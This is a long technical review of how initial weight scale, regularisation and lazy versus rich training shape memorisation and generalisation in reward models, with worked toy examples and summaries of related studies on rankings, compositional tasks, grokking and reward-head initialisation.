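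Training for one epoch limits memorisation. With a learning rate of η, the first step on a comparison raises the preferred response's score by η/2 and lowers the other's by the same amount, opening a gap of only η. If the comparison never comes up again, the gap stays at that size. Ouyang and colleagues reported that a reward model's test loss can rise after one epoch. Zhu and colleagues, who cite that report, propose replacing the recorded labels during training with softer ones based on the model's own predictions, so that rare comparisons have less influence.

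Unlike a table, a neural network computes each response's score from features, many of which appear in more than one response. It can still memorise a comparison by using features that are unique to that comparison.

### An illustration with shared and unique features

This invented example shows how the initial scale affects how much a model relies on shared or unique features. In each of n comparisons, the preferred response has 1 unit more of a shared feature, such as correctness, and c units more of a feature that occurs in no other comparison. The model must score the preferred response exactly 1 higher than the other response, so w + cu = 1, where w is the weight on the shared feature and u is the weight on the unique one.

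Any value of w allows a perfect fit. A diagonal linear network minimises the L2 norm at a large initial scale and the L1 norm at a very small one. The sum of squares to minimise is

w² + n((1 − w)/c)²,

which is smallest at w = n/(n + c²). The sum of absolute values is w + n(1 − w)/c for w between 0 and 1. Moving the whole fit to the shared feature costs 1, while using only unique features costs n/c. The least-L1 fit therefore has w = 1 if n is greater than c and w = 0 if n is less than c.

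The table uses c = 10. A new comparison has the shared feature but none of the unique ones seen in training, so its gap equals w. The memorisation columns show how much the probability of a comparison's correct label falls when training omits that comparison.

| Comparisons (n) | w, large scale | Memorisation, large scale | w, very small scale | Memorisation, very small scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
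| 5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |

With 20 comparisons, the large-scale network gets 83 per cent of each gap from unique features, while the small-scale network uses only the shared feature. With five comparisons, both networks memorise, and the small-scale network does not use the shared feature at all. A small initial scale therefore favours shared features only when enough comparisons support them.

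Woodworth and colleagues' theorem also gives the fits between these limiting cases. With 20 comparisons, w rises from 0.17 at a starting weight of 1 to 0.39 at 0.1, 0.90 at 0.01 and 0.99 at 0.001. With five comparisons, w falls from 0.05 at a starting weight of 1 to 0.03 at 0.1 and 0.003 at 0.01. Reducing the initial scale can therefore move a network towards shared features on one dataset and towards memorisation on another.

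The threshold also depends on how the unique information is spread out. Suppose each comparison has 100 unique features of size 1 instead of one of size 10. The tangent kernel at the start of training and the large-scale fit are the same, because the squares still add up to 100. But the small-scale network now has to put a total weight of 1 on unique features to fit a single comparison, and the same weight on the shared feature would fit all n comparisons. Two comparisons are then enough for the network to use the shared feature instead. This version may be more realistic because text has many incidental properties, although a transformer doesn't keep its features as separate as a diagonal network does.

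The two networks also fit a wrong label differently. If one of the 20 comparisons has its label reversed and needs a gap of −1, both networks still fit all 20 labels. The small-scale network (in the version with one unique feature of size 10) keeps the general rule, w = 1, and stores the exception by giving that comparison's unique feature a weight of −0.2. The large-scale network lowers w to 0.15 and stores most of what it learns about every comparison, whether its label is right or wrong.

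### Compositional and conjunctive representations

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, found a similar effect in kernel models, which learn weights on fixed features. They considered inputs made of several components, such as two digits that the model has to add. A compositional representation encodes each component separately, while a conjunctive one encodes their particular combination. Most representations do some of both.

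"Feature Learning and Memorisation in Reward Models: The Effect of Initialisation" proves that, for an input with two components, the model adds a value for each component, plus another for the combination if it saw that combination in training. The combination's value lets the model fit any training labels, but it contributes nothing to new combinations.

The least-L2 fit spreads its weight over everything in the representation, including combinations, even though the values of the components would be enough to solve the addition task. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. It shrinks every prediction on new combinations by the same factor. When combinations make up a fifth of the representation, that factor is 0.67 if the training set contains only the pairs that include one particular value, and 0.89 if it contains the pairs that include any of four values. More training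 data reduces the leak, just as more comparisons raised w in the large-scale column above.

The effect also appeared in deep networks trained in the ordinary way on pairs of images. Convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits gave compressed predictions for new combinations, as did residual networks and vision transformers trained on photographs. Larger training sets generally reduced the compression.

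In another task, a context signal determined which of two features gave the answer. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted the answer for two thirds of the training examples. Kernel models that failed relied on this shortcut and used the full combination to memorise the remaining third. The deep networks also did worse than chance on new combinations in this version. A reward model that relies on response length and memorises the exceptions would do the same. Lippl and Stachenfeld didn't vary the initial weight scale, so their experiments can't show whether richer training would have reduced either problem.

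### Learning a ranking with an exception

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) studies comparisons that mostly follow a ranking but include a cycle. In the main example, nine items have the order 1 > 2 > … > 9. The training set contains the eight neighbouring pairs and one exception, 6 > 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 therefore form a cycle, while items 1 to 3 and 7 to 9 follow the normal order on either side.

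The model has to learn the training pairs, including the cycle. It should also generalise within a section, for example by inferring that 1 beats 3, and across the exception, by inferring that 3 beats 7. The labels no longer imply that 3 beats 7, because the only chain of comparisons from 3 to 7 runs through the cycle, but Cheng and Lippl defend the inference as a sensible heuristic. They tested it on poker hands, whose winning probabilities contain real cycles, and found that both kinds of inference were usually right.

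Their model is kernel ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus an L2 penalty on the weights. The input contains both items, and the labels are 1 and −1. They assume that the similarity between two pairs depends only on whether the pairs are identical, share an item in the same position or have no such item in common. If these similarities are κ_s, κ_o and κ_d, the representation can be summarised by

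α = 1 − 2(κ_o − κ_d)/(κ_s − κ_d).

α ranges from 0, for a fully compositional representation, to 1, for a fully conjunctive one. A wide network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units has an α of about 0.15.

Cheng and Lippl proved that the model gives each item j a rank r_j. Its output for a pair of items j and k that it hasn't seen is r_j − r_k. For a training pair with label y, the output is

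m·y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k), where m = α/(α + 1/c̃).

A larger c̃ means weaker regularisation. The model combines a ranking with a term that is active only on training pairs, and m determines how much of the recorded label that term supplies directly. For α = 0.15 and c̃ = 10, m is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.1) = 0.6. Without regularisation, m is 1 for any α above 0, and the model fits every training label exactly.

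At α = 0 the model has no stored term, and without regularisation it gives items 4, 5 and 6 the same rank. It generalises correctly on both sides of the cycle and across it, but it can't learn the cycle. At α = 1 every rank is zero, so the model is a lookup table that can store any labels but makes no prediction for new pairs.

Solving the regression for the nine items with α = 0.15 gives the outputs below. Each should be positive.

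| Regularisation | m | 1 over 3 (new) | 3 over 7 (new) | 4 over 5 (trained) | 6 over 4 (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| c̃ = 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| c̃ = 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.002 | 0.40 |

Stronger regularisation weakens all the predictions. At c̃ = 1 it also reverses the order of items 3 and 7, and the model gets a neighbouring training pair wrong, even though that pair agrees with the ranking. Surprisingly, the model still gets the exception, 6 over 4, right.

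### Why regularisation can harm generalisation

L2 regularisation usually helps a model on new data of the same kind, because it discourages fitting noise. In this task it can cause errors across the exception. Cheng and Lippl trace these errors to how the penalty acts on the ranks.

They show that the penalty is proportional to

2/(1 − α) × (sum of squared ranks) + 1/α × (sum of squared stored terms).

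Outside the cycle, the labels require the rank to fall by about 1 from each item to the next. One solution is to give items 1 to 9 the ranks 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −3. This orders items correctly across the exception, but the outer items need ranks far from zero, and the squares add up to 28. Centring the ranks on zero separately on each side gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, 0, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, whose squares add up to only 10. But item 3 now has a rank of −0.5 and item 7 a rank of 0.5, so the model wrongly prefers item 7 to item 3.

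The centred ranks also rise through the cycle, from −1.5 at item 4 to 1.5 at item 6. This is the wrong direction for the pairs 4 over 5 and 5 over 6, so the stored terms have to correct it. Counting each pair in both orders, the squares of the stored terms add up to 33, compared with 6 for the flat ranks. At α = 0.15, storing carries a heavy penalty, and the total penalty is about 106 for the flat ranks and 244 for the centred ones. At α = 0.8, the penalty on storing is light, and the totals are 288 for the flat ranks and 141 for the centred ones. The actual solution falls between the two arrangements and moves towards the centred one as the representation becomes more conjunctive.

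Regularisation pushes the solution in the same direction. Once the model no longer has to fit every label exactly, it can leave errors on the cycle instead of keeping large stored terms. The ranks on the two sides then move towards zero until items 3 and 7 swap places. The model still outputs 6 over 4 because the rising ranks happen to match it, while 4 over 5 and 5 over 6 depend on the stored terms. Longer ordinary sections make generalisation across the exception harder because they need larger ranks to stay apart. Lengthening the cycle has a much weaker effect.

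Although the theory assumes a joint input, its formula gives α = 0 for a scalar reward model of any width or initial scale, provided all responses are equally similar to one another. This is because a scalar model's features for a comparison are the difference between two gradients, which makes comparisons that share only their preferred response exactly half as similar to each other as each is to itself.

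A scalar reward model has no stored term for a particular pair. It memorises a label by changing the scores of individual responses, which also affects every other comparison involving those responses. Regularisation can still cause problems. At α = 0 and c̃ = 1, the output for 3 over 7 is −0.04, the same as in the table.

### Tests on language models

Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four language models, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 2 and 4 billion, on questions such as whether one sports team would beat another. They used real team names, invented team names, and poker hands ranked in either the correct or the reverse order. They trained all the weights in the two smaller models. They also tried two other methods on all four models: LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, and a linear probe, which trains only the final readout.

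The models generally inferred new comparisons correctly on rankings without an exception. With the exception, they still reliably inferred comparisons within a section. Their accuracy on the cycle and across the exception varied widely, and some models were right less than half the time. Accuracy below 50 per cent suggests a systematic error of the kind the theory predicts, because a model that had merely failed to learn would be near chance.

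The researchers used the linear probe to check the theorem more closely. As they increased the regularisation, accuracy on 4 over 5 and 5 over 6 fell much faster than accuracy on 6 over 4. Predictions for 3 over 7 eventually became systematically wrong, while those for 1 over 3 weakened without falling below chance. These results agree with the theorem, but the agreement is less surprising because a regularised linear readout on fixed features is nearly the same model as the theorem's.

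Full fine-tuning is a stronger test because the internal features could change. The fully fine-tuned models also did worse across the exception than within a section, and adding ordinary items reduced their performance more than lengthening the cycle did. The LoRA results fitted the theory less well. If LoRA's rank, which sets the size of the additions, acted like the strength of regularisation, a lower rank should have made the cycle harder to learn. Instead, lowering the rank often improved accuracy, and Cheng and Lippl suggest that LoRA may need a different theory.

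These language models read both items in one prompt, which made them joint comparators that could in principle store the cycle. They were also trained for much longer than a typical reward model, with 10 epochs for LoRA, 50 for the probe and 100 for full fine-tuning. Cheng and Lippl didn't vary the initial weight scale, and they leave open how networks that learn new features would handle exceptions. The shared-feature example suggests that such a network might learn the ranking and store only the exception, but the example assumes a diagonal linear network and a rule that many comparisons support.

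## Experiments that vary the initial scale in small networks

Several research groups have varied the initial weight scale, or a setting with a similar effect, in small networks trained on synthetic tasks. In most experiments, richer training helped the network find a rule that generalised to unseen cases. The main exceptions are a ranking task, which closely resembles learning from comparisons, and a task whose training data contained a strong shortcut.

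### An arithmetic rule with one exception

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained small transformers to apply two arithmetic operations in a row. Each input was a sequence of nine numbers, in which 1 to 4 stood for the operations "add 5", "add 1", "subtract 2" and "subtract 8". The network had to apply two neighbouring operations to the number just before them. For example, 23 followed by 1 and 2 gives 23 + 5 + 1 = 29. The other numbers in the sequence did not affect the answer.

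Four operations make 16 ordered pairs, and 14 of these followed the rule in training. The researchers deliberately gave the pair (3, 4) a wrong answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10. They left the last pair, (4, 3), out of training and tested the network on it. An answer of x − 10 meant the network had combined the two operations, while x − 6 meant it had copied the exception from the mirrored pair.

Each layer's starting weights were drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer, so a larger γ means smaller weights. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the standard deviation from 0.05 to about 0.008 in a layer with 400 inputs, a factor of six, and by a factor of 8.4 in a layer with 1,200 inputs. Changing γ therefore alters the relative scale of the layers as well as the overall scale, and the theory of simpler networks suggests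 that both matter.

The transformers tended to answer x − 10 when their starting weights were small and x − 6 when the weights were larger. At still larger scales, the deeper networks fell below 90 per cent accuracy even on new sequences with familiar pairs, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these networks had stored the answer to each training example separately. GPT-2, a larger transformer design, showed the same trend over a narrower range of γ.

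The accuracies are somewhat inflated because, for each random seed, the researchers tried nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two possible answers. They then averaged over three seeds. The results therefore show which answer a network can reach with a favourable learning rate, but not how often it would reach that answer at a fixed one.

Zhang and colleagues describe the x − 6 answer as memorisation, but it also follows from a general rule, which is to ignore the order of the operations. Swapping two additions or subtractions doesn't change the result, so the five pairs of different operations that training includes in both orders have the same answer in either order. A network that ignores order fits all 15 training pairs, including the exception, by learning ten separate answers, whereas one that combines operations has to learn four operations and store one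 exception. Both x − 10 and x − 6 therefore follow from general rules, and the researchers acknowledge that the unseen pair has no natural right answer. Only the failures at the largest scales resemble the stored-text rule from the earlier reward-model example.

The two solutions also worked differently inside the network. In two-layer transformers that combined the operations, the first layer attached the starting number to each operation separately, and the second layer merged the results. In those that ignored the order, the first layer merged the two operations before the network brought in the starting number. The combining networks also gave inputs with the same answer almost identical representations, even if the operations differed. The order-ignoring networks did not, so their final layer had to learn many more mappings to the output.

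### Learning rate and weight decay

The learning rate and weight decay (which shrinks every weight slightly at each step) also affected which rule the transformers learned. In a three-layer transformer with γ = 0.5, raising either one made the network more likely to combine the operations. For this test, the researchers left both (3, 4) and (4, 3) out of training, because the exception made training unstable at high learning rates.

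In the main experiment, weight decay was probably too weak to explain the results. At the published default settings, it would shrink a weight that received no other updates by only about 11 per cent over the full training run, whereas the starting weights differed sixfold between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8.

The paper's tests on more realistic tasks separate the effects of initial scale and weight decay less clearly, because Zhang and colleagues changed both together. Models with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better than models with large starting weights and weak decay on SCAN, where models turn simple commands into sequences of actions, and on COGS, which tests how models interpret sentences. With 20,000 training examples, both versions scored over 99 per cent on ordinary COGS test sentences but still differed substantially on sentences from outside the training distribution.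 As with the length rule, a random test split would not have revealed the difference.

On PrOntoQA, a set of synthetic reasoning problems, the version with large starting weights took longer to fit the training data as the dataset grew, then became faster as it grew further. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this version memorised small datasets, that memorising became harder with more examples, and that it eventually switched to a reasoning rule. The version with small starting weights fitted the data faster and generalised better at the same dataset sizes. Either the starting weights or the decay could have caused the difference.

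These transformers started from random weights, learned exact answers with almost no noise, and made 210 passes through 900,000 training sequences. A reward model, by contrast, usually starts from pretrained weights and trains on each noisy comparison once.

### Judging whether two inputs are the same

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, measured how many different inputs a network must see before it learns a rule that applies to all of them. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units to judge whether two random vectors, which they called symbols, were identical. The training pairs came from a fixed set of L symbols. Each test question used new symbols, so memorising answers for particular symbols did not help.

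They kept the distribution of starting weights fixed and changed the output scale by dividing the output by a constant γ. They also multiplied the learning rate by γ². Karkada's tutorial describes this method for moving between the lazy and rich regimes. A larger γ again means richer training, but this γ is a divisor and Zhang's is an exponent, so their values aren't comparable. At γ = 1 the network follows the μP scaling. The laziest simulations used γ = 0.00001.

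A few hidden units can solve the task. For two symbols z₁ and z₂ and some direction w, two ReLU units can compute |w · (z₁ + z₂)| and another two can compute |w · (z₁ − z₂)|. The second quantity is zero for any two identical symbols. Subtracting a large multiple of it from the first gives an output that is positive for identical symbols and usually negative for different ones. In the rich simulations, the hidden weights for the two symbols became parallel or opposite, as this solution requires.

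A lazy network can't turn its weights in this way, so it has to rely on statistical differences. For example, the sum of all the entries in both symbols has twice the variance when the symbols are identical as when they differ. These differences are harder to learn from a few examples.

Tong and Pehlevan estimate a rich network's accuracy on new symbols as

½ + ½ Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and L is at least 3. This gives 91 per cent for three training symbols, 95 per cent for four and 97 per cent for five, regardless of how many numbers each symbol contains. The derivation is heuristic, but the simulations matched it closely. For an infinitely wide lazy network, they prove that the error is at most of order exp(−L/d²), where d is the length of a symbol. To guarantee the same error when the symbols are twice as long, a lazy network may need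 up to four times as many of them. This is a worst-case bound, and their simulations were consistent with it.

The advantage also held for images of random patterns and of shapes made from five squares, even though the test shapes were new. In a harder task, the network judged whether two photographs showed the same kind of object, using kinds that were absent from training. Richer networks generally did better again, but the richest did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it may have overfitted individual training images.

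Their network reads both inputs together and uses a logistic loss, so it resembles a joint comparator more than a scalar reward model. The difference between a scalar model's two rewards changes sign when the responses swap places, so it can't represent a symmetric judgement such as "same". The number of different training items mattered separately from the number of pairs, and this result may be relevant to reward models. By analogy, adding new responses might help a lazily trained model more than collecting more comparisons among the same responses.

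### Groups and sums

Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained ReLU networks on simpler symbolic inputs, and varied the starting weights, which they had not done in the image experiments described earlier. In one task, six items were divided into two hidden groups, and the network had to decide whether two items were in the same group. For example, after learning that A matches B and B matches C, it should infer that A matches C.

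The kernel networks failed, as the theory predicts. On a new pair, a kernel model can only add a value for the first item to a value for the second. Suppose A and C are in one group and D and F in the other, and none of the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC appeared in training. The outputs for AC and DF must add up to the same total as those for AF and DC, because both totals contain the values for A and D in first position and for C and F in second. But the first two outputs should be positive and the last two negative, which is impossible if the totals are equal.

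The rich networks generalised correctly. Their hidden units developed identical weights for items in the same group, so a unit that had learned the pairs AB and BC also responded to AC. Lippl and Stachenfeld attribute this to the fact that rich ReLU networks tend to learn a small number of features, which makes it efficient for overlapping pairs to share a unit.

A reward model could have a similar problem when the prompt determines which kind of response is better. People may want a short answer when they ask a factual question but a detailed one when they ask for a tutorial. If a model scores a new combination of prompt and response style by adding a value for each, the prompt's value cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the model would score the same style higher for both prompts. A richly trained model could avoid this by learning how prompt and style interact,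 provided the training data contained enough similar combinations.

Rich training had a mixed effect on the memorisation leak in the addition task. Each number in this task had a value between −4 and 4, and the training set contained all the pairs that included certain values. When these values were −4 and 4, the rich ReLU networks predicted the new sums perfectly, although the kernel theory predicts compressed answers. When the only value was 0, the networks' predictions were still too small. With −2 and 2, the networks were correct on new sums that required interpolation, but not on those that required extrapolation. In the kernel theory, the amount of compression doesn't depend on this distinction.

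### Inferring a ranking from neighbouring pairs

Transitive inference is Cheng and Lippl's ranking task without the exception. The network trains on neighbouring pairs, such as A over B and B over C, and is tested on the others, such as A over C. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, found that models with fixed features inferred the untrained pairs, while rich training made networks generalise poorly.

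A kernel model scores a new pair by adding together one value for each item, which is all a ranking requires. This restriction prevented kernel models from inferring groups in the grouping task, but it helps them infer rankings. A rich network that takes both items as input can learn other solutions, some of which don't extend to new pairs.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has one hidden unit for each order of each training pair. Each unit has a weight of 0.5 on each of its two items in their positions, and negative weights that keep it inactive on every other training pair. The output is the total activity of the units for "first item wins" minus that of the units for "first item loses". This network gets every training pair right. For the new pair B and D, the units for B over C and C over D are both half active, which favours B. But the units for B losing to A and E losing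 to D are also half active, so the output is zero and the network ranks neither B nor D higher.

The network does better on pairs that include the first or last item. The first item, A, never loses in training, so the network has no unit for A losing that would cancel the evidence in A's favour. Its outputs for A over C and A over D are both 0.5.

When the ranking is long, rich training can favour a solution that uses separate units for separate pairs. Rich networks tend to find fits with small weights overall. Each unit needs about the same amount of weight however many items there are, but a single ranking has to spread the items' values further apart as items are added, so separate units can eventually need less weight in total.

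Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers on neighbouring pairs from a ranking of seven images. When the ranking stayed the same throughout training, the transformer stored it in its weights and inferred untrained pairs, doing better the further apart the items were in the ranking. When the ranking changed with every sequence, the transformer had to read it from examples in the input. It learned to find the matching pair and copy its label, and did better than chance on new pairs only if they included the first or last item. Training it on linear regression problems beforehand led it to infer the missing pairs. These experiments varied where the ranking was stored and what the network had learned beforehand, so they don't test the effect of initial scale.

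Some networks can still infer well after rich training. Two-layer networks with very small starting weights can arrange the items along a line and infer the untrained pairs when their input weights are symmetric between the two items in a pair.

A scalar reward model's preferences are transitive at any initial scale, so the failure of rich networks on this task matters mainly for joint comparators. A scalar model can still give the wrong score to a response that appeared in no training comparison, and the initial scale may affect how accurately it scores such responses.

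### Grokking as a late change of regime

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to predict new data correctly only much later. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) explains the delay as a change from a lazy regime, in which the network fits the labels using its initial features, to a rich regime, in which its features adapt to the task. The paper controls how lazy the network is mainly by dividing the labels by a constant, which has the same effect as multiplying the output by that constant.

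The paper notes that earlier work linked grokking to large initial weights. Zhang and colleagues credit *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) with showing that the initial scale has an important influence on whether grokking occurs.

Adding weight decay to the earlier example of 20 comparisons with one shared feature can reproduce the delay. In that diagonal linear network, fitting the labels multiplies one of the two weights on each input, uᵢ, and divides the other, vᵢ, by the same factor, so their product stays constant. Weight decay shrinks both by a factor of e^(−λt), where λ is the strength of the decay and t is time. If the decay is weak, the network stays very close to a perfect fit, but the fit gradually changes to the one that Woodworth and colleagues' theorem gives for a starting weight of s·e^(−λt).

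The table uses s = 1 and λ = 0.001. The target is a gap of 1, and the errors are squared.

| Time | Equivalent starting weight | Training error | Gap on a new comparison | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | below 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 2,300 | 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 4,600 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
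| 6,900 | 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The network fits the training set by time 0.01, but its predictions on new comparisons hardly improve until after time 1,000, when it shifts weight from the unique features to the shared one. Doubling the weight decay would halve the delay. This may help explain why stronger weight decay and higher learning rates pushed Zhang and colleagues' transformers towards the combining rule, because their optimiser multiplies the two to set how much the weights shrink at each step.

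A late change of regime can also make predictions worse. With five comparisons instead of 20, the fit moves towards the unique features, and the test error rises from 0.91 to 0.99 by time 4,600.

Grokking is unlikely to occur in a reward model trained for a single epoch. It might matter if a developer trained a model for many epochs on a small set of comparisons. Early validation results would then be a poor guide to which features the model would eventually use.

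### When rich training favours a shortcut

Rich networks can still rely on shortcuts. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task, a context signal determines which of two features matters. Rich ReLU networks consistently solved the two easier versions but failed the hardest one because they relied on the context signal alone.

The versions differ in how many combinations of features appear only in the test. Each feature has six values, three for each answer. The hardest version removes from training all nine combinations in which the first feature points to the second answer and the second feature points to the first answer. Among the remaining examples, the first answer is correct two thirds of the time in one context, and the second answer is correct two thirds of the time in the other. In the test, the answer that was more common in each context during training is always wrong, so a network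 that relies on context scores zero. In the middle version, which removes four combinations, the context predicts only nine sixteenths of the training answers, and the rich networks learned the correct rule.

Some kernel models solved the hardest version. They needed a starting representation that encoded pairs of components, such as a context with a feature, strongly enough relative to single components. A lazy network with suitable initial features can therefore succeed where a rich network fails. But the kernel models also differed in depth and in the type of hidden unit, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of initial scale.

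An invented set of 20 comparisons can isolate the effect of the initial scale. In each one, the preferred response has 1 unit more correctness. It is 2 units longer in most comparisons and 2 units shorter in a few. Each comparison also has its own feature of size 10, and the network must produce a reward gap of 1 for every comparison. The table shows the coefficients that a diagonal linear network gives to correctness and length, and its reward gap on a new comparison in which the more correct response is 2 units shorter.

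| Comparisons that contradict length | Initial scale | Correctness | Length | Gap on a new short correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Large | 0.13 | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| 2 | Very small | 0 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 3 | Large | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| 3 | Very small | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Large | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 6 | Very small | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network with a small initial scale switches abruptly from length to correctness because it minimises the sum of absolute coefficients. Using correctness alone gives a sum of 1. Using length gives 0.5, plus 0.2 for each contradicting comparison that the network has to memorise. The total is 0.9 with two contradictions and 1.1 with three, so it switches at the third. The network with a large initial scale spreads its weight over all the features and changes gradually. It doesn't give the short correct response the higher score until six comparisons contradict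 length.

When the training data contain two contradictions, the network with a small initial scale memorises much less than the one with a large initial scale. The small-scale network uses unique features only for the two contradictions, while in the large-scale network these features account for 56 per cent of the gap between responses even on an ordinary comparison. However, the small-scale network relies more on length and makes a larger error when the correct response is short.

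With three comparisons that contradict the shortcut, the network with the small initial scale generalises correctly and the one with the large initial scale still doesn't. The threshold depends on the sizes of the features, so this example doesn't show how many such comparisons a real reward model would need. An experiment on reward models would have to vary both the number of these comparisons and the initial scale, since a single dataset could make either scale look better.

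## Reward models that start from a pretrained language model

The small networks in these experiments started entirely from random weights, whereas a reward model built on a pretrained language model starts with very few random weights. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the reward head adds 4,096 random weights, and the rest come from earlier training. The head's weights can still influence how the pretrained features change, because every gradient that reaches the rest of the network passes through the head. Some developers freeze the pretrained weights and train small adapters instead, which add some random weights of their own.

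### The scale of the reward head

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, drew the head's initial weights from a normal distribution written as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the length of the hidden state. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), who reproduced that work with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, write the second number as 1/√(d + 1) and call the original formula a typo, because OpenAI's code has the square root. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes the same square root in OpenAI's code from 2019. Both formulas give a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1) if the second number is a variance in the first formula, as is conventional, and a standard deviation in the other.

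For d = 4,096, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.0156. A hidden state whose entries are about 1 in size has a length of 64, so its starting score has a standard deviation of 64 × 0.0156, or about 1. The gap between two responses' starting scores is usually smaller if their hidden states are similar. With a cosine similarity of 0.9 (where 1 means the same direction), the difference between the hidden states has a length of 28.6 and the starting gap has a standard deviation of 0.45. The average loss before training is then about 0.72, compared with 0.693 when every gap is zero.

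Misreading the formula produces a very different head. The table compares the possible readings and shows how far the head could move from its starting weights under Huang and colleagues' settings. They trained for one pass over 92,858 comparisons in batches of 64, or about 1,451 steps, with a learning rate that fell from 0.000003 along a cosine curve. Their optimiser, AdamW, usually moves a weight by at most the learning rate at each step, so a head weight could move by about 0.0022 in total.

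| How the head starts | Standard deviation of a weight | Spread of starting scores | Largest movement, relative to the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), as in the code | 0.0156 | 1.0 | 14% |
| Standard deviation 1/(d + 1) | 0.00024 | 0.016 | 890% |
| Variance 1/√(d + 1) | 0.125 | 8.0 | 2% |

At the scale in the code, the head can turn by only about 8 degrees from its random starting direction. It can still learn, because small changes to its 4,096 weights add up. If every change were in the right direction, together they could widen the gap in the example above by about 3. But the gradient on the hidden state points along the head, so training keeps pushing the pretrained features in nearly the same random direction.

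The scale of the initial weights has a different role in a value head, which predicts future reward while the policy is training. Hugging Face found that OpenAI's value head started at zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends weights near zero because large ones make the first estimates very inaccurate, which makes reinforcement learning unstable. That advice is about training the policy, so it doesn't show which scale is better for a reward head.

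### Two opposing effects of a larger head

Doubling the head's weights doubles the gradient that reaches the features, but it also halves the distance the features must move to change the score by a given amount.

The two-weight network shows how these effects combine. One weight is the head, and the other is a pretrained feature that starts at 1. Training uses squared loss and very small steps, and stops when the output has risen by 1.

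| Starting head | Share of the first change in output due to the feature | Final head | Final feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 99% | 10.01 | 1.10 |

The feature changes most when it and the head start at the same size. When the head starts at 10, nearly all the learning happens in the feature, but the feature grows by only 10 per cent because a small change in it has a large effect on the output.

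If the reward head starts at zero, the features get no gradient at the first step. Only the head moves, along the average difference between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses. From the second step, the features move along that direction too. Starting the head at zero therefore replaces the random direction with one that comes from the data, but the features still change. In the table, the feature grows by 27 per cent.

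Optimisers such as AdamW weaken the first of the two effects. They divide each gradient by its recent size, so doubling the head hardly changes how fast the features move but still doubles the effect of each movement on the score. With such an optimiser, a larger head should therefore make training lazier, although this is an inference from the update rule, not an experimental result.

Rescaling the scores can also hide the effect of the head's scale. OpenAI's 2019 code multiplied the scores by a constant before training so that they had a variance of 1 on the starting model's responses. If a developer made the head ten times smaller, this constant would become ten times larger, so the starting scores and the gradient on the features would stay the same, but the gradient on the head would grow tenfold. Anyone testing the effect of head scale would have to turn off this rescaling or report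 it.

### How a random head can distort good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied the effect of training a new head and pretrained features together. In a two-layer linear network, training changes the features only in directions that the training inputs cover. The head, which applies to every input, adjusts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones.

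Suppose a pretrained feature has a weight of 1 on correct answers in both maths and law. All the training comparisons are about maths, and the model has to score the correct answer 1 higher than the incorrect one. The ideal head is 1, which would produce the right gap in both subjects. The table shows the results of training the head and the feature together from different starting values of the head.

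| Starting head | Final head | Final weight on maths | Gap in maths | Gap in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| −0.5 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| −2 | −1.82 | −0.55 | 1 | −1.82 |

All five models fit the maths comparisons perfectly. When the head starts at −2, training reverses the maths feature instead of the head, so the model gives the wrong answer the higher score in law.

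A real head has thousands of weights, and about half of them start with the wrong sign for their feature. If the head stays close to its starting value, as it would under Huang and colleagues' settings, much of the adjustment has to happen in the features. If no training comparison involves a property, its random starting score would largely remain. A policy could then gain reward from that property even though nobody had expressed a preference about it.

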